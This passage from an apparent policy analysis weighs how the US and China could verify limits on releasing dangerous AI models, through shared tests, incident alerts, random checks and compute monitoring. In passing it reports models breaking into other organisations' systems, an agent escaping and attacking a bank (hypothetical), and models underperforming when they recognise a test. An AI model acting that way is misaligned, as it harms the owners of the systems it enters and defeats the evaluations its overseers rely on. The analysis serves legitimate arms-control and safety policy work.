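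The two governments would need different evidence to be reassured. Washington mainly wants to know whether Chinese developers will publish dangerous models, which it can see when it happens, while Beijing wants to know what Americans are doing privately with models they have withheld. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a precaution from an American point of view, but to a Chinese official it could also look like stockpiling a weapon.

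A bargain that covered only public releases would therefore do more for the United States than for China. To interest China, the United States might have to add a promise about use, such as not attacking civilian infrastructure with frontier models. Geopolitechs mentions this possibility and compares it to the understandings on hacking the two countries reached under President Obama. Such a promise would be much harder to check, because victims often can't tell who attacked them or whether the attacker used AI.

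### What the World AI Cooperation Organization can do

China has also set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Ma reports that its founding agreement commits it to promoting international cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It can bring governments together, and it could publish voluntary standards or help poorer countries test the models they use. None of the aims Ma lists involves inspecting or punishing developers, so the organisation has no evident way to make DeepSeek or OpenAI hand over a model. Trump's opposition to global rules also makes American cooperation unlikely.

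The organisation could still make a deal between the two countries easier for China to accept. Some analysts think a two-country arrangement would undermine Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries, according to Geopolitechs. If Chinese and American testers agreed on a method and the organisation then offered it to members, Beijing could present it as a multilateral standard.

### What each side would have to see

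Suppose both governments promised that no developer in their country would publish the weights of a model that, with its safeguards off, can usually break into a particular simulated network. Each would want answers to several questions about the other's developers:

| Question | Could the other country find out? |
|---|---|
| Has a developer published a model's weights? | Yes, almost immediately |
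| Is the published model over the line? | Yes, within days or weeks, by testing its own copy |
| Does a hosted model have good safeguards? | Partly, if its testers can open accounts |
| Did the developer test the model before release? | Only from records the developer is willing to show |
| Does the developer have a stronger model in private, and how is it using it? | Hardly at all |

A promise not to train a model is harder to check than a promise not to release one. Training happens inside a data centre, and from outside it can look like any other heavy use of chips. It also need not produce anything the public sees, so a developer could break the promise for months without anyone noticing. A public release can't stay secret, because people have to be able to find the model.

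The drawback is that the other side discovers a broken promise only after the weights are out. Checking can then deter further violations but can't undo this one. To prevent a violation, someone has to test the model before its weights are released. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed that this can be done.

Access is also unequal, because American testers can download China's open models but Chinese testers can't download the strongest American ones. A reciprocal arrangement would require the United States to offer access it doesn't give now.

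### Five ways to check

Shared test methods would expose the fewest secrets. The two countries would agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools a model may use, and each would then test its own developers' models. This would show whether a score means the same thing in both countries. The tools matter because a model that can run code and open files may succeed at an attack that it could only describe in a chat window. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model.

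The hardest cyber tasks could reveal attack techniques, and developers could train their models on any task they had seen. The two sides could avoid both problems by sharing the method and some examples but keeping the final tasks private. Britain and the United States have worked together this way, but China and the United States have only talked about exchanging practices.

As a further step, testers from both countries could run the same tests on a Chinese open-weight model and an American one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, then compare scores and look for the reason for any disagreement. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts worry joint evaluations could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese developers. This objection is serious for private models but weak for weights that American testers can already download. The tests would reveal something about each side's testing skills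 but nothing about withheld models. There is no public sign that the two governments have tried joint testing.

Incident notification is the only one of the five that the two governments have agreed to, at least in principle. It could reveal accidents inside a company that tests of its published models would not. It could also expose the company's security weaknesses and give clues about what its private models can do. According to EconoTimes, neither government had said by mid-November who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

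Three incidents from 2026 show why the threshold matters. OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's systems and, separately, into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, while MiniMax's M4 attacked MiniMax itself. A rule covering any unauthorised access to someone else's systems would include the two OpenAI incidents but not MiniMax's. A rule limited to harm in the other country would, as far as we know, exclude all three, and the channel might then go unused until a crisis.

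In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. An AI agent that escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank might look just like an American government hacker. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous reaction. But a government could also use such a warning to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so it would need to include technical details that the other side could check.

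Third-party evaluators could examine private test results and unreleased models. But Geopolitechs expects China to reject "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders see the weights, training data or code, and American companies would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors. A "black-box" test exposes much less because evaluators see only the model's answers, but they can't easily be sure that the developer has given them its real model.

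The UK's AI Security Institute and Concordia AI have each tested both Chinese and American models. But the UK is a close American ally, and Concordia is based in Beijing. There is no public sign that both governments have accepted any one evaluator.

Random checks could reduce how much an evaluator needs to see. Before a release, a developer would give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of each test record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The evaluator would then choose some tests at random and repeat them on the developer's own machines. If the developer had faked 10 of 200 results and the evaluator repeated 30 tests, the evaluator would have about an 81% chance of picking at least one fake. It wouldn't need to copy the weights or see the other 170 records. Random checks wouldn't catch a developer that skipped the most worrying test or supplied a weaker model. The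 two sides would therefore also have to agree on a list of tests and a way to confirm which model was running.

Monitoring computing power could detect large training runs, which the other methods mostly miss. Inspectors could use chip sales, electricity consumption, or logs from data centres and the chips themselves. This would expose the size and location of data centres and perhaps their customers, including military ones. It wouldn't show how dangerous a model is or whether its developer plans to publish it, so it is much more useful for checking a pause in training than for checking a promise about releases.

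The United States has a partial, one-sided view of China's computing power, because its chip export licences show some of what China buys. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as China tries to develop its own. The United States will therefore learn less and less about China's computing power from licence records. A reciprocal system would also have to give China information about American data centres, and nothing the two governments have announced includes that.

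### The sceptical case, applied to both countries

A developer trying to evade an agreement could train its model to score just below the agreed threshold, knowing that users could easily restore the missing skill. It could also let someone else release the weights in a staged leak. A model that recognises a test may underperform without anyone telling it to. Testers can reduce these problems by training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible and varying the tasks, but some cheating will probably succeed in either country.

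Officials may also protect local companies. Hangzhou benefits from having DeepSeek, as Shanghai does from MiniMax, so their local governments might not look hard for violations. During China's campaign against air pollution, some local officials interfered with air-quality monitors to hide the problem. Beijing responded by sending its own inspectors, which suggests it can overcome local resistance when it cares enough about the result.

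In the United States, much of the reluctance to regulate comes from President Trump, who said in September that he was hesitant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Local interests also matter. California, home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, enforces its own law on frontier developers.

Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would last, because Congress or the next president could undo it. They have some reason to, since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after 30 years. Americans have reason to doubt Chinese promises too, because China's leaders can reverse a policy suddenly and without public debate, as they did with technology companies between 2020 and 2022.

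The most common suspicion is that the other side is talking only to gain time. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Some Chinese observers say that the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Either theory can explain almost any offer, so neither helps much in judging whether an offer is sincere. But talking gains time only if the other side slows down while it waits, and neither government has agreed to do that.

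A broad agreement would be risky now, as sceptics rightly argue, but small reciprocal steps would risk little even if they failed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two governments could also hold a drill in which each sends a practice alert and the other has an hour to get a qualified engineer on the phone. They could jointly test two models that anyone can download. If China sent only diplomats, or the United States refused to include an American model, the other side would learn something useful after only a few meetings.

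Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because a government that planned to cheat later could easily pass these early tests. The main benefit would be that the two sides would have tests they both trust and a working alert channel. They could then try a more demanding step. For example, each government could have its own institute test any unusually capable model before a developer publishes the weights, and send the other government a summary a week before publication.

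This would affect Chinese developers more, because they release the weights of more of their best models. To balance this, the United States could give the same notice before American companies launch their strongest hosted models, and let Chinese testers use the public versions. The other government would learn that someone had tested the model even from a summary that left out every dangerous detail, and it could compare the reported results with its own once the weights were released.
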